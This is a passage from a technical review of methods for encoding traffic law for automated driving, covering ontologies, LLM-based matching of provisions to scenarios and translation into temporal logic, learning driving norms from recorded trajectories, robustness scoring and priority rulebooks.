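An ontology can keep that connection. It is a formal catalogue of kinds of things and the relations between them, with rules that let software draw conclusions. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) uses two linked ontologies to record why a car has to stop at a German pedestrian crossing. One describes the road, signs and people, and the other connects facts about them to manoeuvres and the legal source.

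The source is § 26 of the StVO, which requires drivers to give way to pedestrians who foreseeably intend to use a crossing. Under the accompanying administrative guideline, a valid crossing must have sign 293, the stripes on the road, and sign 350, a blue sign, indicates that a crossing is there. Salem and colleagues first analyse the case as German lawyers do, by posing a question, setting out the relevant law, applying it to the scene and stating the result. They then write the analysis as a chain of rules:

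1. If sign 293 is in the area ahead, the car has detected the stripes.
2. If the car has detected both signs and is near them, there is a valid pedestrian crossing.
3. If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
4. If a pedestrian intends to cross, the car keeps its lane and stops.

An engineer can trace this chain from the stop back to § 26. One link, the assumption that standing near a crossing shows an intention to use it, does not come from the statute.

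That assumption fails in their other test scene, where a pedestrian steps into the road between the car and the crossing. The pedestrian does not count as near the crossing, so the software infers no intention to cross. The car continues at its normal speed and hits the pedestrian. Software had already confirmed that the rules did not contradict each other, but that check could not detect a missing case.

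Salem and colleagues repaired the rules by dropping the condition on the pedestrian's exact position, a change that German court decisions support. The car now stops for every pedestrian on the pavement close to a crossing, presumably including people waiting for a bus. This is a clear example of model uncertainty. The ontology made the faulty assumption easy to find, which is the main advantage its designers claim for it. But they built it by hand for two scenes, and a traffic code covers many more.

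### Matching provisions to scenes with a language model

Jian and colleagues try to automate the matching for a whole body of law. They divide four Chinese national traffic laws and one national standard into paragraphs, then split any paragraph that covers several scenarios. This gives 310 provisions, each about one kind of scene.

To describe the scenes, the researchers merge three international standards into a taxonomy, a tree of 227 nodes. Its main branches are road, infrastructure, traffic management, environment, objects and digital information. Each node is a tag, such as /Road/Intersection/T-intersection. They label every provision with the tags that apply to it, to score automatic methods against the labels.

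The language model Qwen3-8B matches provisions to tags by answering, for each pair, whether the provision describes a scenario that includes the tag. With 310 provisions and 227 tags, this takes about 70,000 yes-or-no questions. Recall is the share of the correct tags that a method finds, precision is the share of its chosen tags that are correct, and F1 combines the two in a score between 0 and 1.

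| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone (zero-shot) | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Model alone, with step-by-step thinking | 0.939 | 0.230 | 0.348 |
| Model fine-tuned on labelled provisions | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
| Ordinary retrieval of relevant passages | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
| One learned anchor per node | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

The model on its own finds nearly every correct tag, but four out of five tags it chooses are wrong. Jian and colleagues think it relies on what usually occurs together in the world. For example, it often links a provision that only mentions traffic lights to junctions and pedestrian crossings, where traffic lights tend to be. After fine-tuning, the model instead misses most of the correct tags, because each provision has only a few and the model learns that "no" is usually the right answer. Ordinary retrieval helps by adding passages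 from an official document on scenario categories to the question, but more than half the chosen tags are still wrong.

An anchor is a sequence of 20 artificial tokens, each a string of numbers with no readable meaning, that accompanies every question about one particular node. Training on the labelled provisions adjusts these numbers but leaves the language model unchanged. The anchor for "T-intersection" can therefore capture which wordings in the law refer to T-junctions. Jian and colleagues report that, on provisions held back from training, the anchors achieved an F1 score 29.1 percentage points higher than ordinary retrieval.

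In their further tests, a single anchor for all 227 nodes scored only 0.260, worse than the model alone, so the anchors have to be specific to each node. Written definitions of each node, worked out from the legal texts, scored 0.764. Most of the improvement is therefore available without training anchors, although the definitions made each question about 17 times longer. An anchor of five tokens did almost as well as one of 20.

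### What matching errors would do on the road

A system can apply a rule that does not apply to the situation, or miss one that does. If it wrongly applies a work-zone speed limit on an open motorway, the car might slow down when the driver behind does not expect it. A system that monitors other drivers would raise false alarms about people who are driving correctly. If the system misses a rule to yield, the car drives past somebody it should have yielded to, and its monitor does not report the violation.

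Jian and colleagues' system collects all the tags for the current scene, adds the more general tags above them in the tree, and retrieves a provision only if all of the provision's tags are on the list. An extra tag on a provision can therefore make the lookup miss a rule that applies, while leaving out a tag can make it retrieve the provision in scenes where it doesn't apply.

If the model wrongly adds the tag "pedestrian crossing" to a provision about obeying traffic lights, the lookup will skip that provision at lights without a crossing, and the car will have no rule there against driving through on red. If the model instead leaves "work zone" off a provision that lowers the speed in work zones, the remaining tags may fit almost any road, and the car would then slow down almost everywhere.

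With the anchors, about one correct tag in twenty is missing, and about one chosen tag in four is wrong. Wrong tags are the more common error, and if nobody checks them, they can make the lookup miss a rule. Checking is therefore worthwhile, and a person could check the tags of 310 provisions in a few days.

### From provisions to requirements, maps and a field test

Once the system has retrieved the applicable provisions, the same language model turns them into requirements. It first classifies each provision as mandatory or prohibitive by looking for words such as "should" and "not allowed", then extracts the behaviour that the provision requires or prohibits. To test this, Jian and colleagues used OnSite, a Chinese collection of 5,897 driving scenarios. They split the scenarios into 104,608 segments wherever a feature such as a road marking changed, merged segments with identical tags,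 and wrote reference requirements for the 896 distinct tag combinations.

The evaluation measured how much the words of the derived requirements overlapped with those of the reference. The full pipeline scored 0.733 for mandatory behaviour, against 0.364 for the best alternative, and 0.772 against 0.390 for prohibitions. The model alone scored 0.234 and 0.152. It did well on questions about the law from the Chinese driving test, but often failed to identify which parts of that law applied to a given scene.

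Word overlap is a crude measure of legal accuracy. If the reference is "yield to pedestrians" and the output is "yield to vehicles", the score is 0.67 because two of the three words match, even though the output names the wrong road users. The pipeline scored lower, 0.592 and 0.675, on a stricter measure that compares pairs of neighbouring words. Although these scores are good evidence that the pipeline beats the alternatives, they give little reason to think a car could safely rely on its output.

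Jian and colleagues also attached derived requirements to OpenStreetMap data for more than 1,500 km of road in nine areas of the United States and China where robotaxis operate. The result resembles the map of Lippert and colleagues, except that software adds the rules. This makes the map much easier to extend and to update when the law changes, but also makes errors in the rules more likely.

The field test took place at a national competition in China with 20 automated driving systems from research institutions. The cars drove on real roads among virtual traffic, and a monitor in the boot checked their trajectories against the derived rules. In 15 scenarios, more than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians. Seventeen of the 20 systems crossed lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's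 results were accurate.

The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke violations, so 85% is not an estimate of how often such cars break the law in ordinary traffic. The monitor's task was also easier than in real driving, because it received the exact positions of the virtual vehicles as data and did not have to detect them. The test shows that a monitor can apply derived rules in real time when it has the exact positions of the other vehicles.

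### Translating provisions into logic

Requirements written in ordinary language still have to be put into a form a computer can evaluate. One option is to have a language model interpret them while the car drives. In their 2025 survey, Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system that retrieves the traffic law relevant to a scene, such as a school bus with flashing lights, and has a language model advise the planner to stop. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a language model to choose manoeuvres but checks them against formal traffic rules in a separate verification step, on the grounds that rules in a prompt can be ambiguous. Someone must first write those rules as formulas, and several groups now use language models to do this.

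An early attempt, *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024), translates traffic rules into metric temporal logic. Its test set was 50 rules, drawn mainly from the StVO and the Vienna Convention. GPT-4, with two worked examples in its prompt, got 44% right when it wrote the formula directly and 73% when it first broke the rule into parts. Most of the remaining errors were wrong logical connectives. For example, a rule that begins "at roundabouts and crossroads" applies at either, so the formula needs "or". If the model copies the "and", the formula never applies, because a car can't be at both at once.

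*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn et al., 2026) reports the same confusion two years later with GPT-4.1. It translates 20 rules about the solid white line, taken from German court decisions, into the logic programming language Prolog. The model first identifies who must do what, then describes the scene in full, including facts that the rule takes for granted, and only then writes code. This method got 15 rules (75%) right, against 12 for prompting with 19 examples and 11 for the same prompting with rules in simplified English. A lead of three rules out of 20 is small, and the 75% is not comparable with TR2MTL's 73% because the rules and the target language differ.

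None of the methods could handle a rule that forbids drivers to start overtaking when the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. They all failed to link the ban to the narrow lane. Zin and colleagues found these mistakes by reading the output, which is practical for 20 rules.

For larger numbers, researchers have automated part of the checking. The simplest check is for grammar. A parser and a template in the prompt eliminated ungrammatical formulas from TR2MTL's best results. A list of permitted terms reduced inconsistencies such as "overtake" in one formula and "overtaking" in another. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes test scenarios. Its checker also verifies which vehicle each clause may control, and returns errors to the language model for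 repair.

A formula can pass all of these checks and still mean the wrong thing. TR2MTL ran each translation five times and took the majority answer, which removes occasional slips but not mistakes the model makes every time. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) describes a test of whether everything a formula permits also satisfies a set of safety constraints. If the constraints are right, this catches dangerous formulas, but not harmless ones that misstate the law. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), which covers 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code, checks faithfulness directly with a round trip between text and logic. It counts two versions as equivalent only if each strongly implies the other. *LLM-Assisted Tool for Joint Generation of Formulas and Functions in Rule-Based Verification*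 (2025), which concerns rules for checking road maps, relies on human reviewers to catch well-formed but wrong output.

The most ambitious check so far is in *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026). Two language models, each run at two settings, independently translate the same law into formulas. The system converts the four formulas into automata to find short sequences of events that one formula allows and another forbids. Other runs of a language model then judge whether each sequence fits the text of the law, and the translating models revise their formulas until they largely agree. The idea is that judging one sequence is easier than writing a whole formula.

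Saha and colleagues applied this to 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words. At first, the four formulas had the same meaning for only a quarter of the sections. After up to eight rounds of revision, the system settled on a formula for 107 of them, one of which was trivially true. For each of the other 106, human raters judged whether one sequence that the formula forbids broke the law, and found that it did in 89 cases (84%).

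That figure is an upper limit on accuracy, because a formula can forbid the right thing in one sequence and still allow too much elsewhere. The formula that Saha and colleagues print as an example of the system's strengths allows too much. Virginia requires drivers to pull over and stop when an emergency vehicle approaches with its lights and siren on, and to stay there until it has passed. The formula only requires the car to be stopped at the side of the road at some later point, with no deadline. A driver who blocks an ambulance for a mile, lets it past and only then pulls over would satisfy it. Raters who judge only whether forbidden sequences are illegal cannot find this fault. They would also have to judge sequences that the formula allows, which Saha and colleagues suggest for future evaluations.

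They identify a shortage of terms as the main limitation. The formulas drew on a library of 352 basic facts prepared by another language model, and when a law needed a fact that was not in the library, the translation became vague. For example, Section 46.2-868.1 defines aggressive driving through specific offences such as speeding and following too closely, but the system reduced it to a formula meaning "never drive aggressively". A monitor using that formula would still need a definition of aggressive driving.

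## Learning normal driving from recorded trajectories

Applying a ban on aggressive driving requires limits that the statute does not contain, and recordings of real driving are an obvious source for them. Recordings can also make up for a missing map. Open-pit mines were an early place to try this, because their roads move as digging proceeds and hand-drawn maps soon go out of date.

In a mine, a U-turn is normal in a parking area but dangerous on a haul road, the route on which trucks carry ore and waste, even if the truck's speed and steering are identical in both places. Worrall, Agamennoni and colleagues (2012) use this example in *A Context-Based Approach to Vehicle Behavior Prediction* to explain why safe rules of operation depend so heavily on context. This was the premise of a larger project that aimed to detect risk, alert the operator and eventually take over some control of the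 vehicle.

### Context areas from truck movements

The 2010 method infers "context areas" from the trajectories of a group of vehicles that share a site. This works because vehicles move differently in different places. Trucks on a haul road travel fast in two opposite directions and seldom stop, while in a parking area they move slowly, stand for a long time and leave at any angle. In outline, a program could lay a grid over the site, calculate the typical speed, standing time and spread of headings in each cell, and merge neighbouring cells with similar figures. *Mining GPS data for extracting significant places* (2009), by Agamennoni, Nieto and Nebot of the same University of Sydney group, identified important places from the raw GPS points of haulage vehicles at a mine in Western Australia.

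The trajectories only identify the areas. The rules come from the mine's safety management, which has already decided what vehicles may do in each type of area. Once an area is classified as a haul road, a truck that turns round there has deviated, but the same turn in the parking area is not a deviation.

Operators' bad habits therefore do not change the rules, but they could still affect how a program labels the areas. If operators often turn round at a wide spot on a haul road, the tracks there will begin to look like those of a parking area, and the program might label it as one. The ban on U-turns would then no longer apply in the place where operators break it most.

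Errors in the GPS data can also distort the areas. *Road Graph Generator* (2024) describes a method that maps roads on a Norwegian construction site by finding the junctions and then connecting them. The method found every junction and road when the data had little or no noise, but did worse where noise was heavy or GPS updates were consistently missing. A safety system that relied on such a map could fail to apply a give-way rule at a junction the method had missed.

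Worrall's doctoral thesis, *Providing situation awareness in complex multi-vehicle operations*, explains that context serves to filter out false alarms that annoy operators and distract them from driving. It covers installations at several mines in Australia and Indonesia that give real-time feedback based on each mine's safety rules. Orchansky, Worrall and colleagues (2010), in *Designing a user interface for improving the awareness of mining vehicle operators*, presented the warnings as sounds and images, and concluded from use at working mines that the information can make operators more aware of danger.

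Prevented accidents are hard to count. Ward, Worrall and colleagues (2013) point out in *Comprehensive data collection and context based metric evaluation for safety monitoring* that accidents are rare and people seriously underreport near misses. The group therefore measures behaviour known to precede accidents instead. This is sensible, but a mine cannot directly confirm from these measurements that fewer broken rules have meant fewer injuries.

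### Weather and fatigue

Rules can also depend on the weather and on how tired the operator is, but a GPS track records neither. A system needs another source for this information, such as a weather station or the shift roster.

Regulators treat driving conditions and operator fatigue differently. According to WorkSafe New Zealand's *Planning for roads and other vehicle operating areas*, whoever draws up a mine's plan must consider road conditions, including the time of day, visibility, temperature and weather. *Roads or other vehicle operating areas* (2025), a consultation draft from Australia's NSW Resources, puts road rules in one layer of protection and operator fatigue in another, "fitness to operate", along with medicals and drug and alcohol checks, so fatigue bears on whether somebody should be driving at all.

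It could also change a limit. In the RSS formula for following distance, a tired driver has a longer response time. If that time rises from one second to two and nothing else changes, the minimum gap at 20 m/s grows from 56.5 to 91 metres. Putting the new response time into the formula is easy, but knowing how tired the driver is is difficult.

### A camera that learns the usual directions

A system can also treat whatever is common as normal, without written rules. *Detecting unusual activities at vehicular intersections* (Salas, Jiménez and colleagues, 2007) modelled the directions in which vehicles usually move at each pixel of a camera image. *A Machine-Vision System to Detect Unusual Activities Online at Vehicular Intersections* (Canchola Magdaleno, Salas Rodríguez and colleagues, 2009) extended this into a real-time system and tested it at a busy junction in Querétaro, Mexico. One camera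 looked down from a 28-metre tower, and a second watched a traffic light's green lamp because the team had no access to the light's controller.

During training, the software subtracts the fixed background from each image, which leaves moving patches that should correspond to vehicles. It tracks each patch and records its direction at every pixel it covers. For each pixel, it fits a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, to the recorded directions. The traffic lights at this junction cycle through three states, and the software learns a separate set of mixtures for each.

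Suppose that at one pixel, while the lights favour north–south traffic, 80% of vehicles head due north and 20% bear right at 45 degrees. The headings in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. A car two degrees off due north is very close to the peak of the northbound curve. One that swerves 20 degrees to the left, perhaps around a pothole, is about seven times less likely than the first car. One that heads 60 degrees to the left, into a forbidden turn, is about 60 million times less likely than the first.

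While the system runs, it multiplies these likelihoods along the vehicle's path to get a score, and it reports an unusual event if the score stays below a threshold for several images in a row. The system does not learn what a red light means. It uses the state of the lights as context, and a car that crosses on red stands out because few recorded vehicles moved that way when the lights were in that state.

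If too many unusual events occur in one traffic-light cycle, the software assumes that it has lost track of the lights and looks for the start of green again.

The test covered 31.5 hours of daytime traffic over four days, or 113,195 images. The system correctly reported 477 cases of running a red light and 825 forbidden movements, along with 2,335 false alarms. The false alarms make up nearly two-thirds of the reports, but Canchola Magdaleno and colleagues express them as 2.1% of all images, which makes them seem less common. The results do not include violations that the system missed.

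Most of the false alarms came from irregular vehicle movements or from the software splitting one vehicle into several patches, a measurement error that the model could not distinguish from a strange manoeuvre. Lefèvre and colleagues object that handwritten rules cannot account for uncertainty, then present learning from data as the alternative. This system produces a likelihood where a simple rule gives a yes-or-no answer, but the likelihood measures how unusual a movement is and does not account for possible errors in the camera's measurements.

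It also ignores how much data the model was trained on. Training used ten cycles of the traffic lights, or about twenty minutes of traffic. A legal turn that nobody made in that time would look as suspicious as an illegal one. Canchola Magdaleno and colleagues acknowledge that an event may count as unusual because it happened at the wrong time or because the training data contained too few examples of it.

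Many later detectors of unusual trajectories replace the bell curves with a neural network that learns to predict or reconstruct ordinary paths, and they treat a large error as the sign of an anomaly. Such a network can use a vehicle's whole path and its neighbours' movements, which a model of single pixels cannot. These detectors still flag unusual paths as suspicious, so a longer and more varied recording does as much as a better network to prevent false alarms over normal turns missing from the recording.

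### Training on drivers who ran the light

A system can also learn what violations look like if the recordings contain enough of them. The US Department of Transportation sponsored a project that recorded more than 5.5 million vehicle approaches at three junctions. Aoude, Desaraju and colleagues (2011), in *Behavior Classification Algorithms at Intersections and Validation using Naturalistic Data*, used the 3,018,456 approaches recorded at the junction in Christiansburg, Virginia. Radar units measured each vehicle's speed and position twenty times a second from about 150 metres before the junction, and another device recorded the state of the traffic lights. The drivers did not know about the experiment.

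The researchers labelled a driver as violating if the vehicle crossed the stop line after the light turned red and continued at least three metres into the junction within half a second. They labelled drivers who stopped before the line on amber or red as compliant. After discarding faulty tracks, they selected 1,673 violating and 13,724 compliant trajectories.

They trained two kinds of classifier. One uses a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes. Its inputs here are distance to the junction, speed and acceleration. It classifies the driver at every measurement, and a Bayesian filter combines the results into a running probability that the driver will commit a violation.

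The other uses hidden Markov models, which describe behaviour as a sequence of unobserved stages, each with its own typical measurements. The researchers trained one model on compliant drivers and one on violators. For a new driver, the program calculates how likely the latest measurements are under each model and compares the ratio of the two likelihoods with a threshold.

These models use several measurements, including the braking needed to stop at the line, v²/(2·x·g), where v is the speed, x the distance and g the acceleration of gravity. The program has to decide whether the driver will stop when the car is 1.6 seconds or 10 metres from the junction, whichever comes first, so that the driver still has time to react to a warning. At 15 m/s, 1.6 seconds is 24 metres, and stopping would take 4.7 m/s², almost half of g. A driver who means to stop has normally begun to brake before then.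 The handwritten speed rule for junctions uses the same physics with a braking rate of 4 m/s² chosen by an engineer, whereas the recordings determine how much weight these models give to the required braking.

The initial tests used 400 of the trajectories. Changing the settings trades missed violators for false alarms:

| Classifier | Violators caught | Compliant drivers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
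| Support vector machine, cautious setting | 74.4% | 5.1% |
| Support vector machine, middle setting | 84.7% | 7.1% |
| Support vector machine, sensitive setting | 89.8% | 11.2% |
| Hidden Markov models, middle setting | 94.6% | 11.2% |
| Hidden Markov models, sensitive setting | 97.9% | 16.9% |

The hidden Markov models detected more violators at the same false alarm rate, but a five-point difference on only 400 trajectories is weak evidence. *Driver Behavior Classification at Intersections and Validation on Large Naturalistic Data Set* (Aoude, Desaraju and colleagues, 2012) later extended the work to a larger dataset.

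A classifier with this performance would also work poorly on an ordinary street. If one in a hundred drivers who meet an amber or red light runs it, the hidden Markov models at their middle setting would give about twelve false alarms for each correct one.

These classifiers have a clear advantage over the Querétaro camera because they define a violation by law, using the stop line and the light, so running a red light would still count as a violation even if it were common. However, they need a lot of recording, as more than three million approaches at a permanently instrumented junction yielded 1,673 usable violations. Both systems are also tied to the sites where they were trained, especially the camera, because its pixels show one particular piece of road.

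### Fitting a formula to recorded driving

Specification mining automatically infers a formal specification from recorded behaviour, so unlike a classifier it produces a readable rule. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell et al., 2026) defines the task as finding a formula that good examples satisfy and bad examples violate. Recordings of ordinary traffic rarely include labelled bad examples, so a simpler procedure is to choose a template formula, fit its numerical parameters so that the recorded driving only just satisfies it, and test the result on held-out recordings.

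For following distance, a template in the notation used for the German rules could be:

G ( same lane ∧ in front ⇒ time gap ≥ c )

The time gap is the distance to the car in front divided by the follower's speed, and c is the blank to fill. Suppose that ten drivers, each followed for several minutes, had these shortest gaps in seconds:

2.6, 2.1, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7, 1.5, 1.4, 1.3, 1.1, 0.4

All ten drivers satisfy the rule for any minimum time gap c from 0 to 0.4 seconds. A limit of zero would be useless, because anyone who has not crashed obeys it, so the procedure takes the largest value that fits, 0.4 seconds. The closest follower's robustness, the margin by which a driver satisfies the rule, is then exactly zero. Because this one tailgater sets the limit for everybody, an engineer might let one driver in ten fail, which raises c to 1.1 seconds.

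Ten more drivers, kept aside for testing, had shortest gaps of 2.4, 2.0, 1.9, 1.6, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 seconds. The last column of the table below gives the braking that a follower would need under the RSS formula if the car in front made an emergency stop at 8 m/s², with the one-second response time used earlier:

| Drivers required to pass | Fitted limit | Gap at 20 m/s | Test drivers who fail | Braking needed |
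|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.4 s | 8 m | 0 of 10 | 20 m/s² |
| Nine of the ten | 1.1 s | 22 m | 2 of 10 | 9.3 m/s² |

Ordinary cars cannot brake at 20 m/s², so the looser limit is unrealistic even though all the new drivers pass the test with it. Even 9.3 m/s² is more than the car in front manages, and the RSS proof requires the follower to brake less hard than the car in front. Testing on held-out data can show that a limit was overfitted to the first ten drivers, but not that both groups follow too closely, because they share the habit.

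An engineer could use the RSS formula itself as the template, but it has four parameters, and many combinations of them fit the same recording. For example, a 34-metre gap at 20 m/s is just long enough for a driver who reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², and also for one who reacts in 1 second and brakes at 6.4 m/s². Recordings of gaps alone cannot distinguish these drivers, so the engineer has to measure response time or braking in another way.

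### Searching for the template too

Software can search over templates as well as numbers. In *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples*, Mell, Bastani and colleagues (2023) present Quivr, a system for engineers who want to find particular driving patterns in video, such as one car turning in behind another. They report that setting the numbers for a single pattern by hand can take up to an hour. Quivr tries out patterns with blanks, called sketches, and looks for numbers that classify a handful of labelled trajectories correctly.

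In one Quivr example, one car drives at a speed of 0.9 and then 0.6, and another at 0.5 and then 0.8. Only the second car, which speeds up, should match. With the sketch "speed at least p, then speed at least q", the second car matches if p is at most 0.5 and q is at most 0.8. To exclude the first car, q must also be above 0.6. Another labelled example would narrow this range for q. When several patterns remain possible, Quivr presents more trajectories for the user to label.

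The search is manageable because raising a limit can only make fewer trajectories match. If the first car matches at some pair of limits, it will match at every lower pair, so the program can discard all the lower pairs at once. Quivr directly finds the boundary between limits that match and limits that don't by calculating a score much like robustness, with "and" replaced by the smaller of two values and "or" by the larger. This made the search five times faster than the best earlier pruning method, which finds the boundary by repeated halving. On a set of 17 tasks, including traffic video and mouse behaviour, Quivr was also substantially more accurate than neural networks.

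Labels affect what a system can learn from recorded driving. If an engineer marks a 0.4-second gap as a bad example, the learned minimum gap must be above 0.4 seconds, regardless of what most drivers do. The limit then depends on the engineer's judgement of individual recordings, which is often easier to give than a numerical limit.

Labels do not guarantee a sensible rule, however. Kouteili and colleagues show this with a grid game in which a player crosses a frozen lake without falling into any of three holes. From two successful games and two failures, their program correctly inferred that the player must eventually reach the goal, but it also inferred that the player must never move up. The second rule correctly separated the successes from the failures, although it had nothing to do with the holes. A player program built from this rule went straight down into a hole.

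The researchers added that failure to the examples and ran the program again. The new rule avoided two of the holes, but the player fell into the third. After one more failure, the rule covered all three. It also worked on boards of other sizes with the holes elsewhere, because it compares the player's position with the holes' positions rather than memorising squares. Across a suite of similar small games, the method needed at most 20 examples to win every time on new boards.

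Earlier mining methods mostly required people to reduce the recordings to true-or-false statements first. Kouteili and colleagues' program works directly from the numbers and learns how they change from step to step, which would be useful for speeds and distances. But the small grid game in their study is far simpler than traffic, and correcting the rules relied on the player falling into holes. Developers can let a simulated car crash as often as they like, but on real roads they have to wait for failures, and a false rule can fit all the evidence until a failure contradicts it.

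### Common faults and rare necessities

Fitting a rule to recorded traffic makes common faults count as nominal behaviour. More than a third of the vehicles in the German motorway recordings failed to keep the legal safe distance as Maierhofer's group defined it, so a limit learned from those recordings would have to permit many of these violations or classify a large part of the traffic as abnormal. Collecting more data does not help, because it only makes the estimate of how people tailgate more precise.

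Rare manoeuvres cause the opposite problem. Drivers seldom form an emergency lane, cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry or follow a police officer's signal through a red light, so a model of usual driving would flag these manoeuvres even when they are correct. More recordings help here, but only if they include the reason for the manoeuvre. A system trained on a thousand examples of cars pulling over to the side of a motorway, without the ambulance they were making way for, would learn that drivers sometimes do this for no reason. It would then be slower to detect a driver who really had no reason.

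## From a broken rule to a danger alarm

Once an engineer has chosen a limit or software has fitted one to recordings, a monitor can detect when a driver breaks it. A broken rule alone is a poor reason to sound an alarm. A car one metre too close breaks the same rule as a car thirty metres too close, and drivers sometimes break a rule because obeying it would be worse.

### Scoring a series of gaps

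Robustness, the margin by which a driver satisfies a rule, becomes negative when the driver breaks it. For the rule "always keep at least the minimum distance", the calculation takes the gap at every moment, subtracts the minimum distance, and keeps the smallest result:

robustness = smallest value of (gap − minimum distance) over the whole period

Suppose a car follows another at a steady 20 m/s and the rule is a two-second gap, so the minimum distance is 40 metres. A sensor measures the gap once a second while the car in front slows down and then speeds up again:

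| Time | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 46 m | 43 m | 39 m | 36 m | 38 m | 42 m |
| Margin | +6 m | +3 m | −1 m | −4 m | −2 m | +2 m |

The robustness is −4 metres, from the reading at three seconds. Other temporal logic formulas get scores in a similar way. "And" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" takes the larger, as in Quivr. "Not" reverses the sign, and "eventually" takes the largest value over time.

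Because "always" keeps the score of the worst moment, the score for a whole drive can never recover. If the driver keeps 60 metres back for the next hour, the robustness at the end is still −4. That suits a test report, but a system that decides whether to warn someone now should score only a recent window, such as the last three seconds.

The score also ignores how long the breach lasted. If the gap had stayed at 36 metres for the last three readings, the robustness would again be −4. Halder and colleagues found this a serious problem for planning. Two paths round a broken-down vehicle that stray equally far from the lane can get the same score even if only one returns to it. They therefore add the size of the breach at each moment to the time since it began, and take the worst total. If one second counts as much as one metre, the first series of gaps scores −5 and the second −7.

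An engineer could also add up the shortfalls, which gives 7 metres for the first series and 13 for the second. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for automated driving software, tested how much such choices matter. They used a public dataset in which people had chosen between pairs of possible paths in 92 traffic scenes. Switching from the worst shortfall to the sum changed the preferred path in only six comparisons. Rewording the rule about keeping to the correct side of the road, so that it applied only to the centre of the car instead of its whole outline, changed 69 preferences and lowered agreement with the human choices from 81% to 79%.

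### Several rules and one response

A car must obey many rules at once, and their scores come in different units, so it makes no sense to take the minimum of −4 metres and −3 km/h. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour et al., 2021) therefore rescales every violation to a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means compliance. It combines these numbers over time for each road user, and then across all the road users to whom the rule applies. At each stage the engineer can choose a maximum, a sum or something in between. A maximum makes driving too close to ten pedestrians no worse than driving too close to one, while a sum can make ten trivial breaches add up to a serious one.

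Averaging across different rules is riskier. Halder and colleagues give the example of one rule scoring −100 and another scoring 0.1. The average is about −50, which makes a severe violation look half as bad because the driver obeyed the other rule.

A threshold then turns the score into a response. In the example above, a system might warn the driver when the gap is more than 3 metres short and brake when it falls below 15 metres. It would warn once, at three seconds, or not at all if it required two such readings in a row. The braking threshold has to be much stricter than the warning threshold because unnecessary hard braking can get the car hit from behind, while an unnecessary chime is irritating. When the gap is this close to the threshold, a measurement error of a metre or two can trigger or suppress a warning.

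When the ego vehicle finds that its own plan breaks a rule, the natural response is to look for another. In the arrangement Halder and colleagues describe, a planner first looks for a path that obeys every rule, and a second program may try to repair one that doesn't. If both fail, a third planner looks for the path that breaks the rules least. Because the car would then be breaking rules deliberately, a remote operator or an automatic checker should approve the path. Without approval, the car carries out an emergency manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

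"Breaks the rules least" needs a definition, because the paths on offer may break different rules.

### Rulebooks

The best-known definition of a rulebook comes from nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene, not just those of the ego vehicle.

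They advise engineers to think about what the car should do when it has to break the rule. If a speed rule scores 0 for compliance and 1 for any violation, a car already over the limit has no reason to slow down. If the score is the time spent above the limit, a car that must speed will do so as briefly as possible. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting somebody still brakes.

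Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some higher-ranked rule.

Censi and colleagues apply this to a car that meets an obstacle too late to stop. It can stay in its lane and hit the obstacle, or cross a double solid line and miss it. With some illustrative scores:

| Path | Collision (higher priority): impact speed | Solid line (lower priority): time across it |
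|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 8 m/s | 0 s |
| Cross the line | 0 m/s | 2 s |

Crossing does worse than staying in lane on the line rule but better on the collision rule. The collision rule ranks above the line rule, and no rule ranks above it, so the car should cross. This would be true even if the car had to spend a minute on the wrong side, because no amount of line-crossing outweighs a collision. A monitor that checked only the line rule would raise an alarm when the car crossed, even though crossing is correct.

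Chang and colleagues cite two real cases. A scooter rider fell into the road in front of a Waymo car, which swerved into the next lane and nearly into oncoming traffic. A Tesla drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Both cars left their lanes, so a lane rule alone is hardly enough to distinguish the two cases. Under a rulebook that ranks avoiding collisions above keeping to the lane, and keeping to the lane above passenger comfort, the Waymo's manoeuvre is acceptable and the Tesla's is not.

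The ranking becomes more contentious when every option ends in a crash. In a second version of the obstacle example, crossing the line means hitting an oncoming car. Censi and colleagues split the collision rule in two and rank avoiding collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault above avoiding collisions that somebody else causes. The car then stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. They present this as capturing the idea behind RSS. But a strict ranking keeps the car in its lane even if hitting the obstacle means a crash at 15 m/s and hitting the oncoming car means only a scrape at 2 m/s. The law may well assign blame this way, but few people would want their car to choose the worse crash to avoid blame.

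A rulebook can also leave priorities open. Suppose a car can stay in its lane and pass close to an obstacle, or leave the lane to give the obstacle more room. If neither the lane rule nor the clearance rule outranks the other, both paths are acceptable and the developer may choose. A regulator could publish a short rulebook for everybody, and countries or companies could add their own priorities without reversing existing ones.

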